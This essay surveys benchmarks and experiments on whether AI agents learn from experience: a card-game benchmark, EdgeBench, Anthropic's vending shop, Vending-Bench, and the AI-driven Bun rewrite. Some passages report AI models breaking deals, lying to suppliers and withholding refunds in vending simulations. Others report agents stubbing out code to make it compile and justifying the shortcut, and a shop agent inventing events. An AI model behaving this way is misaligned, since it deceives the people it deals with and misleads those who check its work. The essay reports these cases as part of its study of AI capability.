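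Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark, reviewed the first version in July. The auditors praised the game as a test of play but wrote that, as a test of continual learning, it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the set-up might keep models from showing an ability they have. They found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of strategies. Their suggestions included making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and timing compactions to fall between stages of the game.

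Epoch declined these suggestions. It regards organizing notes and coping with compaction as part of the ability it wants to measure, and it prefers to test systems much as customers would use them. But it accepts that EBR-bench probably understates how much models could learn.

Epoch's own experiments support the auditors' worry. In August, it compared two compaction settings, one that summarised the record at 250,000 tokens and another that did so when the context window was about 90% full. With the earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Changing one harness setting could therefore affect the score about as much as the first strategy guide did.

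Whether Epoch was right to decline depends on the claim being tested. A critic can fairly cite a test with ordinary software to show that the agents on sale don't learn from practice, but would have to try the better note-keeping before claiming that language models can't learn this way. There is some reason to expect it to help, since Claude Opus 4.8 gained much less on Continual Learning Bench when Xiao and colleagues stopped their system from revising its notes.

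### The card that Epoch banned

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model to do very well. According to a summary on Epoch AI's page of Benjamin Ou's reports, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card lets a player bypass much of the game, including the need to manage fatigue and travel efficiently. Earlier models had also used the card, but none had worked out how much it could do.

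On 22 September, Epoch banned the card and removed it from all the reference material. It said it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model can find "one weird trick". It also checked several other leading models and found that the ban made no significant difference to their scores.

The ban is debatable. Good players learn from experience to notice when one card is far stronger than the rest, and Epoch itself calls the strategy legitimate. The best of its human participants used it too, so the ban makes the comparison with people less even, because the top human score comes from games with the card and new models have to play without it. On the other hand, a test that one discovery can solve provides little evidence about whether an agent improves at anything else, and few jobs have a single trick that makes the rest of the work unnecessary.

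Astra's perfect scores also don't show whether it learned from practice. It might have discovered the trick during a practice game, written it down and repeated it. It might just as well have recognized the card's power when it first read the text, without any practice. Epoch therefore needed a separate measure of improvement.

### Ten playthroughs against two

Epoch introduced such a measure, the learning score, in late July. It runs each model under two conditions. In a long run, the agent has ten playthroughs, and only the last two count. In a short run, it has only two, and Epoch tells it to score as high as it can from the start. The learning score is

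*L* = (better of the last two scores in a long run) − (better of the two scores in a short run).

Suppose one model gets 13 objectives in both conditions, and another gets 6 in the short run and 10 in the long one. The first model is the better player, but its learning score is 0, while the second model's is 4. Using the better of two games in both conditions keeps the long run from having an extra chance of a lucky result.

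The learning score resembles the gain that Asawa and colleagues measure over a sequence of problems. One difference is that an agent in the short run may still take notes in its first game and use them in its second, so the score measures only what eight further games add and leaves out anything the agent learned from the first.

In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. A negative score means a model did worse after eight practice games than without them. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained between two and three. Epoch attributes the change to better note-taking and says more capable models have tended to write better notes.

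Five objectives is almost a quarter of the maximum, so this is a substantial improvement if it holds up. But Epoch planned to test each new model in three settings, normally with five runs in each, and the highest of several results is likely to be partly luck. Epoch also changed the test between July and October, including by fixing a bug in the game and telling agents more clearly that they had to discover the objectives themselves. The clearer instruction might account for some of the rise by encouraging agents to explore during practice.

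It is also unclear how far play would improve with more games. Epoch tried runs of 18 playthroughs over the summer but dropped them in September because the extra games cost a lot and had little effect. Those results came mostly from models that had learned little from the first ten games, so they don't show whether Opus 5.5, released the day Epoch announced the change, would keep improving.

People's learning scores are not directly comparable with agents'. Nobody can reset a person's memory, so Epoch subtracted the better of each participant's first two scores from the better of their final two. The participants knew that their first games would not count and could have used them to explore, which would exaggerate their improvement. But Epoch read the game records and found that they had made an earnest effort from the start, so the effect may be small.

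The learning score also separates improvement through play from improvement between generations of models, which people often confuse. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had a year earlier, but they were already better in their first games. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that on another of Epoch's card-game benchmarks, leading models could barely win a few months earlier, and now win more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. This improvement between generations isn't evidence that any of the models gets better by playing. If a developer trained a model on Earthborne Rangers, its scores in short and long runs would probably both rise, but its learning score might not change.

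An employer may not care about the difference if the new model does the job well on its first day. The difference matters when the job involves things that no developer could have trained for, such as the habits of a particular finance department. The October figures may also be out of date. Epoch's benchmark page still gave them in early December, but newer models were available by then, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) tested those two on office tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

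### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the same month as EBR-bench's launch, gave a very different impression of the same models. This benchmark, by the research team Seed at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, has 134 tasks, ranging from software engineering and mathematical proof to finance and games. Agents can work on each task for at least 12 hours. Human experts took an average of 57 hours per task on those for which the researchers recorded their times.

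The agents get two kinds of feedback. They can run their own tests as often as they like, and they can submit their work to a separate judging program, which checks it against hidden cases or criteria and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. For some of the office tasks, the program gives several rounds of comments, as a client reviewing a draft would.

In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100 over 12 hours. Only 27 of the agent's 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The largest jump came when the judge's scores for separate parts of the work showed that one part, the motion of the two black holes, scored much lower than the others. The agent then worked only on that part and raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0 within about an hour.

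Progress on single tasks was irregular. ByteDance Seed's announcement of *EdgeBench* (2026) describes some agents that improved steadily, some that stopped early, and some that made no progress for hours before a breakthrough. The average over all tasks was much smoother, and followed the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)^β).

Here *S*(*t*) is the best score so far after *t* hours, *S*ₘₐₓ is the level the curve approaches, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β determines how steeply it rises. If *S*ₘₐₓ is 60, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is one hour and β is 1, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and about 53 after eight. Each doubling of the time adds less than the one before. The curve is called log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models in the main comparison, averaged 39.0 after two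 hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve.

The researchers offer a theory of why the curve has this shape. They picture a task as a network of small parts, where each solved part makes its neighbours easier to solve. If *x* is the share of the attainable score that the agent already has, progress depends both on *x*, because solved parts help, and on 1 − *x*, because fewer parts remain:

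d*x*/d(log *t*) = β*x*(1 − *x*).

Solving this equation gives the log-sigmoid curve. The curve uses the logarithm of time because the researchers assume each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do. They say the pattern can break down, for example when one bottleneck holds up the rest of a task.

The average *R*² is 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but a close fit is easier to get here because the curve tracks the best score so far, which can never fall, and averages hundreds of runs. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. The curve's forecasts are better evidence that it is useful. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the remaining 5.5 hours to within about a point for all five models.

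### Is it learning?

An agent's best score might rise only because it had more chances to be lucky. To test this, the researchers had Opus 4.8 spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. It worked continuously in one, and in the other it made six separate two-hour attempts from scratch, of which only the best counted. Continuous work scored 43.0 and separate attempts scored 36.1, so luck does not explain all of the improvement.

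The continuous agent kept its files as well as its experience, however, so it could do better by building on unfinished work even if it had learned nothing. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 6.9-point difference came from this and how much from learning.

Keeping more text in view also helped on 42 tasks, where Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, and 4.4 points higher after twelve hours. In Earthborne Rangers, however, the same model scored 3.4 points lower when Epoch delayed compaction until the window was nearly full. A long record may be more useful when the agent is still working on the same files than when the record contains old games whose details no longer matter, but neither study tested this explanation.

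*EdgeBench* also claims that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which different models had similar scores on their first attempt, about 7 out of 100 on average, and measured how many points each model gained in two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as many points as GPT-5-Codex, released 221 days earlier in September 2025. That is a doubling about every 74 days. A line fitted to the leading models over the whole period gives the slower rate of one doubling about every three months.

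Similar first scores make it less likely that newer models already knew the answers, but newer models may have other advantages. They may write more reliable code or answer faster, and so make more progress in two hours without being any better at learning from feedback. The researchers reply that newer models did not always submit more often, and that a larger share of their submissions improved on their previous best. This is evidence that they worked more effectively, but the cause could be better engineering skills as well as better learning. The trend also cannot continue for long on this measure, because a model that starts at about 7 points can gain at most 93.

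### From one task to the next

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept improving for hours on *EdgeBench* in the same month that Ou and Burnham found no improvement from either in Earthborne Rangers. The results are compatible because the benchmarks test different things. On *EdgeBench*, an agent usually improves one piece of work, and its earlier fixes remain in place. In Earthborne Rangers, the player loses all progress at the end of a playthrough, so only what it has learned can help in the next one.

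*EdgeBench* measures something like an expense checker submitting this month's report to the finance department and correcting it in response to objections until the department accepts it. If the checker then makes the same mistakes in next month's report, it has completed a task without learning the job. Testing whether it learned the job requires a new report and a comparison with a checker that never saw the first one.

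The *EdgeBench* judge also usually gives an agent feedback on how good its work is, and sometimes on what is wrong with it. In Earthborne Rangers, the agent has to work out which events count towards its score and which of its many decisions caused a bad day, so even an agent that takes good notes finds it harder to learn from a playthrough. *EdgeBench*'s eight games are closer to Epoch's test, since agents play many episodes and need strategies that work in more than one. Opus 4.8 averaged 39.3 on these games after 12 hours, but without a run that removes the earlier episodes, that score doesn't show how much it learned from them.

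EBR-bench tests only whether learning carries over between very similar tasks, because the second game has the same rules, cards and objectives as the first. An agent that learns to avoid fatigue in ten playthroughs might apply the lesson to a different card game, or might have to learn it again. Epoch's learning score stops at the tenth playthrough, so it can't show which would happen.

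## An AI shopkeeper and a scorecard: jobs that need several capacities at once

Epoch chose Earthborne Rangers to measure one capacity, but most jobs require several. A shopkeeper has to remember what suppliers charge, learn what customers will pay, tell good advice from bad, and explain why a price has gone up. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, gave this job to a Claude model.

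### A shop in a refrigerator

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator in the company's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The shopkeeper, an agent called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices, talk to customers on Slack, and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesaler. Claudius also had tools for keeping notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window.

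Claudius quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk and refused orders for harmful substances. But it lost money, which Anthropic shows in a chart without stating a total. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which it then sold at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

The table lists typical errors from this phase and the next. The last two columns are judgements based on Anthropic's accounts, since neither phase tested the capacities separately.

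| What Claudius did | Capacity it may have lacked | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Offered discount codes again days after announcing their end | Memory or continual learning | It gave in to customers who asked |
| Sold metal cubes below cost | Memory of what it had paid | It quoted prices without any research |
| Kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where it was free, even after a customer pointed this out | Learning from advice | Poor reasoning about prices |
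| Told customers to pay into an account it had made up | Memory of the account details | It filled a gap with a plausible invention |
| Ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack that cost $15 | None of the five | Poor business judgement |
| Believed an unsupported claim about how a department had voted | Discounting unreliable advice | Training to be agreeable |

The discount codes are the best evidence of a failure to learn. An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed with the criticism and, after more discussion, announced a plan to abolish the codes, but it later offered discounts again. It had evidently understood the problem, so it had either lost track of its decision or remembered it and given in anyway. Telling these apart would require knowing whether the plan was in the model's context when it offered the next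 discount. Anthropic calls learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this phase, but it also suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to say yes.

Claudius could sometimes learn from people. When an employee suggested taking pre-orders for specialised items, it set up and advertised a service for this. But it adopted bad suggestions about as readily as good ones.

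Its strangest failure began on 31 March 2025, when it reported a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but there was no such person. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, and its notes described an invented meeting at which Anthropic's security team told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, so it can't be attributed to any one missing capacity. But Claudius gave a false explanation of its own behaviour, and its notes now contained an invented event that it could later have read as fact.

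### Better tools, and a manager with the same faults

The second phase went much better. According to Anthropic's December report, *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a database of customers, suppliers and orders, an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a tool for setting reminders. It could also collect payment before ordering. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

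Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds, and doubled store credits. In one message it gave revenue as $2,649.20, the target as $15,000 and the gap as $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots, which would limit how much one could learn from the other.

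A simple procedure helped more. When a customer asked for a new product, the prompt now made Claudius check the price and delivery time before replying. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. But Anthropic's staff noticed the repeated mistake and wrote the rule to prevent it, so people did much of the learning from experience that the job required.

It is impossible to tell how much each change contributed, because the model, the tools and the prompts all improved in the same period, and the customers had also grown tired of haggling.

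Many of the remaining errors are not obviously connected to memory or learning. Both agents were ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered another employee work as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also confused a vote on Cash's name with a vote on who should run the business, and announced that a member of staff was the new chief executive. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters run the experiment in their newsroom, the agents started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

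### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs has a simulation that, unlike a real office shop, can be run again with the same customers. *Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced the first version and found that agents often got worse over long runs, even though every sub-task was very simple. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money in its account at the end, averaged over five runs.

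The test puts heavy demands on memory. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an agent writes 60 million to 100 million tokens in a run, while its context window holds 69,000. It can therefore see only about a thousandth of that output at once and relies on notes and reminders for the rest.

In results from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished the year with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, as TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly eight times Opus 4.6's total, but no person is reported to have earned that much.

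The latest results come from a version in which several models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones because the models were competing.

It is also doubtful that the model with the highest balance is the best shopkeeper. Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar but kept the money. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, lied to suppliers about other offers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. An employer would count these as failures, but they can raise the score in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus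 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 does much worse than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but is better behaved than other recent Claude models. Its lower balance may partly reflect more honest trading, so it is not clear evidence of weaker memory or planning.

An agent's final balance is a poor guide to which capacity it lacks. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, makes this point about business simulations in general and lists several attempts to do better, including one that traces gains and losses to particular actions. None of the results above compares an agent with the same agent working without its experience, as Continual Learning Bench does.

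### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

The successful rewriting of Bun in May 2026 suggests that practical jobs don't require one worker to have all five capacities. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, started it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and crashes and memory leaks were a constant problem. The language Rust prevents many such errors automatically. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate them.

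In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July, Sumner (2026) describes completing the rewrite in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5. He used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. At normal prices the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner works at Anthropic, which has owned Bun since December 2025, so he had an interest in a good result.

Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. Willison (2026), a software developer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version not yet on general release, which fits Sumner's claim that Claude Code already ran on the Rust version. The software company Prisma ran a script that had made the old version use more and more memory. The old version passed 900 mebibytes after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version stayed at or below roughly 118 mebibytes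 over 4,096 repetitions. The stable release followed in August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*).

### How files and tests stood in for memory and learning

The copies of Claude worked from two shared files, so none of them had to remember the whole project. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide. Other agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table. Any agent could begin with an empty context window, read the guide and the table, and translate its share of the 1,448 source files consistently with the others.

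Sumner also corrected the instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the first full run, agents began undoing one another's work with commands that affected shared files. He had Claude add a rule against those commands, and the run could continue. Later, some agents made the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, and wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. The reviewing agents were then told to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification. A human team would have learned these lessons by talking, but here one engineer noticed each problem, and a change to the instructions reached every agent at once.

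The agents got feedback from software. Rust's compiler, which translates the code into a program the computer can run, produced about 16,000 error messages, and the workflows divided these among the agents as jobs. The next source of feedback was Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks and worked on both versions because they were written in a third language. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The agents did not need to learn from experience which of their translations were bad, because failing tests identified them.

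Explanations mattered less for the same reason. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They were instructed to assume the code was wrong, and they saw none of its author's reasoning, so a persuasive but unfaithful account of why it worked could not influence them.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to this reliance on tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why the tests missed so many bugs in the old version if they were good enough to justify accepting a million lines that no person had fully reviewed. Part of the answer is that a translation has an easier standard to meet, because it only has to behave as the old program did. Tests can detect many differences between the two versions even if both share some undiscovered bugs, but they can't detect a difference in behaviour that nobody thought to test. Sumner reports 19 known cases in which the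 port broke something that had worked, all since fixed.

Most of these came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig always runs a command placed inside an "assert" check, while Rust's "debug_assert!" leaves it out of the finished product. Claude copied one such line, and a feature that updates web pages during development stopped working in some projects. As with the shortcuts in ConceptARC, Claude followed the surface pattern and missed the underlying rule.

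### Jobs without a test suite

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely writes that repeating the rewrite would require a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. He also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds Fable best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions".

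Claudius had almost none of this support at first. When it set a bad price, it got no error message like a compiler's, and the loss showed up only later, mixed with the effects of many other decisions. It couldn't rerun a conversation with a customer to see whether a firmer answer would have worked. Its customers also kept inventing new tricks, whereas the Zig code stayed the same while the agents translated it.

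Managing staff, negotiating, teaching and social work probably resemble the shop more than the port. Success in these jobs is hard to define, feedback is slow, and much of what a worker needs to know is about particular people and isn't written down. A social worker, for example, can't try five approaches on the same family and keep the one that works.

Many jobs fall in between, and employers can make them more like the port by writing rules and checks, such as automatic tests that expense claims stay within spending limits. But someone has to update the checks when the policy changes. Building them also takes a lot of work, and Bun's team had spent years on its tests before any agent used them.

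### A scorecard with ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines the combination another way, by measuring ten abilities and adding up the scores. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% would be AGI.

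| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but the score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Long-term memory storage includes remembering the gist of a story, repeating a short text exactly after a delay, and applying a user's corrections consistently without a reminder. Retrieval is a separate ability that covers how fluently and accurately a model draws on what it already knows.

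The scorecard overlaps only partly with the critics' five capacities. Persistent memory corresponds closely to storage, and concept learning is part of on-the-spot reasoning, which includes a task of finding the rule behind a set of observations. Social learning is covered at most by a test of understanding other people's mental states. Explainability and data efficiency have no category of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean it could do 57% of jobs, or of any one job.

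The zero for storage depends on whether the harness counts as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test an AI's underlying abilities, and they distrust tasks that it could solve by compensating for a weakness, as an agent does when it uses a notebook. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of several definitions of AGI, accepts that an established theory of intelligence gives the scorecard a stable basis. But it argues that the developers of such a score still choose the conditions for testing memory and how to weight and combine the abilities, and that they should disclose these choices.

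The scores are also old. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), posted in November, still used the 2025 figures, so there may be no widely accepted scores for 2026 models. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that reasoning would now score higher.

### Eighty-one or zero

Adding up abilities lets a strength make up for a weakness. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is

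(9 × 90 + 0)/10 = 81%.

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

(90⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%.

By the first measure the system is most of the way to AGI, and by the second it has not started.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is too generous. Human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. He uses a family of averages in which a number *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

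*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*).

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, tends to the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and tends to the lowest score as *p* falls without limit. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

These figures are less reliable than they look. A score of zero would make the result zero for every *p* of 0 or below, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true value is zero. Replacing zeros with one hundredth would give nearly 40% for the same model. The geometric mean also penalizes a low score only lightly once it is above zero. If the weak ability in the example improved from 0% to 10%, the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 72%, while the arithmetic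 mean would rise only from 81% to 82%.

Fourati points out that GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to his figure of 24% than to the arithmetic mean. But ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test long-term memory, the ability that lowers his figure most, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

Any average is the wrong measure for a particular job, because each capacity has to reach the level the job requires. Being strong in mathematics can't make up for having too little memory, so Fourati is right that averages can hide a decisive weakness. But a low score in a capacity does no harm if the job requires little of it. In the Bun port, files and tests reduced how much each agent had to remember and learn, and one engineer supplied much of what was still needed. Claudius's employers did something similar when they wrote its procedures, but they could not write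 one for every trick a customer might try.

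## One cause or several: frozen weights and the proposed remedies

Claude Sonnet 3.7's weights didn't change during the month it ran Anthropic's shop, so what it learned about its customers lasted only if it was in the notes. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents this as a central weakness of current AI systems. These systems have two very large memories, the weights and the context window, but "no pathway connects them", so whatever a model learns in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

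If frozen weights are the common cause of the gaps, one advance could close several of them. The LessWrong essay argues that AGI may then be closer than expected, provided no other major obstacle turns up.

### Why the weights stay fixed

During training, a model makes predictions, and the training program changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. These changes normally stop when the company releases the model.

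Companies have reasons to keep the weights frozen. If every conversation changed them, hostile users could teach a model to be racist. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds that a company would need to work out how to protect privacy, deal with deliberately planted false data, and go back to an earlier version after a bad update. One exception is Cursor, which makes software for programmers. It has trained its Composer model on data from customers' work and updated it as often as every five hours.

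The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers first saw in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. A model with three weights can show how it happens. Suppose the model predicts a company's hotel limit by adding a weight for "hotel" to a weight for one of two cities, and all the weights start at zero.

The model first trains on London, where the limit is £180. It predicts £0, which is £180 too low, and the usual training method divides the correction equally between the two weights involved, so "hotel" and "London" both become 90. Then it trains on Paris, where the limit is £150. It predicts 90 + 0 = £90, which is £60 too low, so "hotel" rises to 120 and "Paris" to 30. The prediction for Paris is now right, but the one for London has risen from £180 to 120 + 90 = £210, although the model was given no new information about London.

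| After training on | "Hotel" | "London" | "Paris" | London prediction | Paris prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 90 | 90 | 0 | £180 | £90 |
| London, then Paris | 120 | 90 | 30 | £210 | £150 |
| Both, alternating until nothing changes | 110 | 70 | 40 | £180 | £150 |

The last row shows that the model could store both limits. It forgot the London limit because both tasks use the "hotel" weight and the second round of training contained no examples of the first task. In a large network, tasks share enormous numbers of weights.

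One solution is to mix old examples with the new ones, as in the last row, but this is slow and expensive for a large model. Another is to freeze "hotel" at 90 and let only "Paris" change, which gives the right answer for both cities. Low-rank adaptation, a popular way of customising models, similarly freezes a model's weights and adds a small set of new ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that this works for small changes but not for large new skills.

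A system that learns tasks one after another can fail to distinguish between categories from different tasks, even if it forgets nothing. AI Engineer's *Continual learning* gives the example of a system that learns to tell cats from dogs and later cows from horses. It may still be unable to tell a cat from a cow, because it has never had to choose between them.

Forgetting is already manageable in narrow tasks. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) used five years of Bosch data to test models that had to learn to predict maintenance needs for 25 product configurations as they entered production. Methods designed to prevent forgetting lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration. However, these were not language models, and they did the same job throughout.

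### What lasting updates would change

Persistent memory would benefit most directly from updating the weights. In the earlier expense example, a search missed the new London limit because the claim mentioned only King's Cross. A model with the limit in its weights might not need to search.

But weights don't store exact figures reliably. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology for training existing models on new facts. The researchers invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, which no model could already know about. After training with Synapse, Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of questions correctly, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. Gemma 3 reached 79.07%, compared with 53.73%. The advantage was largest on questions that required connecting several events. However, the trained models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as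 a hurricane's wind speed, where an ordinary database search did better.

Lasting updates would spare an agent from rereading the same examples, but they would not make it more data-efficient. It would still need as many examples to learn from, and might need more. Synapse uses another language model to write artificial news articles, questions, and right and wrong answers about each event, while a person may need to read the news only once. In-context learning often generalises better from a few examples than training does, according to research cited by Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) in *Position*. Updates after release would also not reduce the amount of text that pre-training requires, which is the gap that BabyLM measures.

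Concept learning depends even less on whether the weights can change. The models in the ConceptARC study had all the examples in their input when they used a shortcut, and GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game with fixed weights. Updating the weights could preserve a good concept for later use, but it would also preserve a shortcut.

Advice from colleagues would also last longer if agents could update their weights. In Liu's chains of agents, much of what one agent had learned never got into the notes for the next, and weight updates might preserve more of it. But changes to one model's weights are hard to transfer to a different model, while any model can read a plain-text note. Lasting updates also don't help an agent judge whom to trust. If an agent had trained on the false warning about green blocks, finding and removing the error would be harder than deleting a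 line from a file.

Explainability is the capacity most likely to get worse if a model's weights keep changing. Updating a model does not make its stated reasons more faithful, and it makes them harder to check. For example, an auditor who submits an expense claim twice, changing only the department, needs the model to be the same both times. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* makes the same point about government safety tests, which examine a fixed model and remain valid only until the next update. An agent that keeps notes has this problem too, since its behaviour changes as the notes do, but an auditor can read the notes, or clear them and repeat the test.

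Frozen weights are therefore a direct cause of the memory gap and contribute to the gaps in data efficiency and social learning. They do little to explain why a model picks the wrong rule or gives a false reason for its answer.

### Better notes and longer contexts

The least drastic remedy keeps the weights fixed and improves what the harness stores and retrieves. Of the proposed remedies, it has the best evidence from leading models, which improved with experience on Continual Learning Bench and in Earthborne Rangers without any change to their weights.

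Dorovatas and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. Besides the familiar problems of rising costs, missed searches and outdated entries, they point out that models tend to reason worse over very long contexts. They also argue that a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its surroundings.

Better engineering may reduce all of these problems except the last, and ReHarness already corrects some outdated notes. The objection about frozen models is harder to answer, because a note can state a fact or a procedure but may not convey a skill that takes a person months of practice. Neither the month-long shop experiment nor the Earthborne Rangers games provide direct evidence on this, because neither compared notes with weight updates.

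### Separate modules for fast and slow memory

Dorovatas and colleagues propose combining notes with occasional training. Their system has a working memory for whatever the current task needs, a long-term memory for facts and experiences from earlier tasks, and a core model that does the reasoning and whose weights change only rarely.

While the agent works, it moves useful information into long-term memory and retrieves it when a similar case comes up. In quiet periods, it replays stored experiences and trains the core model on what they have in common. An expense checker could apply a new £180 limit immediately by retrieving it from long-term memory. After thousands of claims, training might make the core model generally better at recognising suspicious ones.

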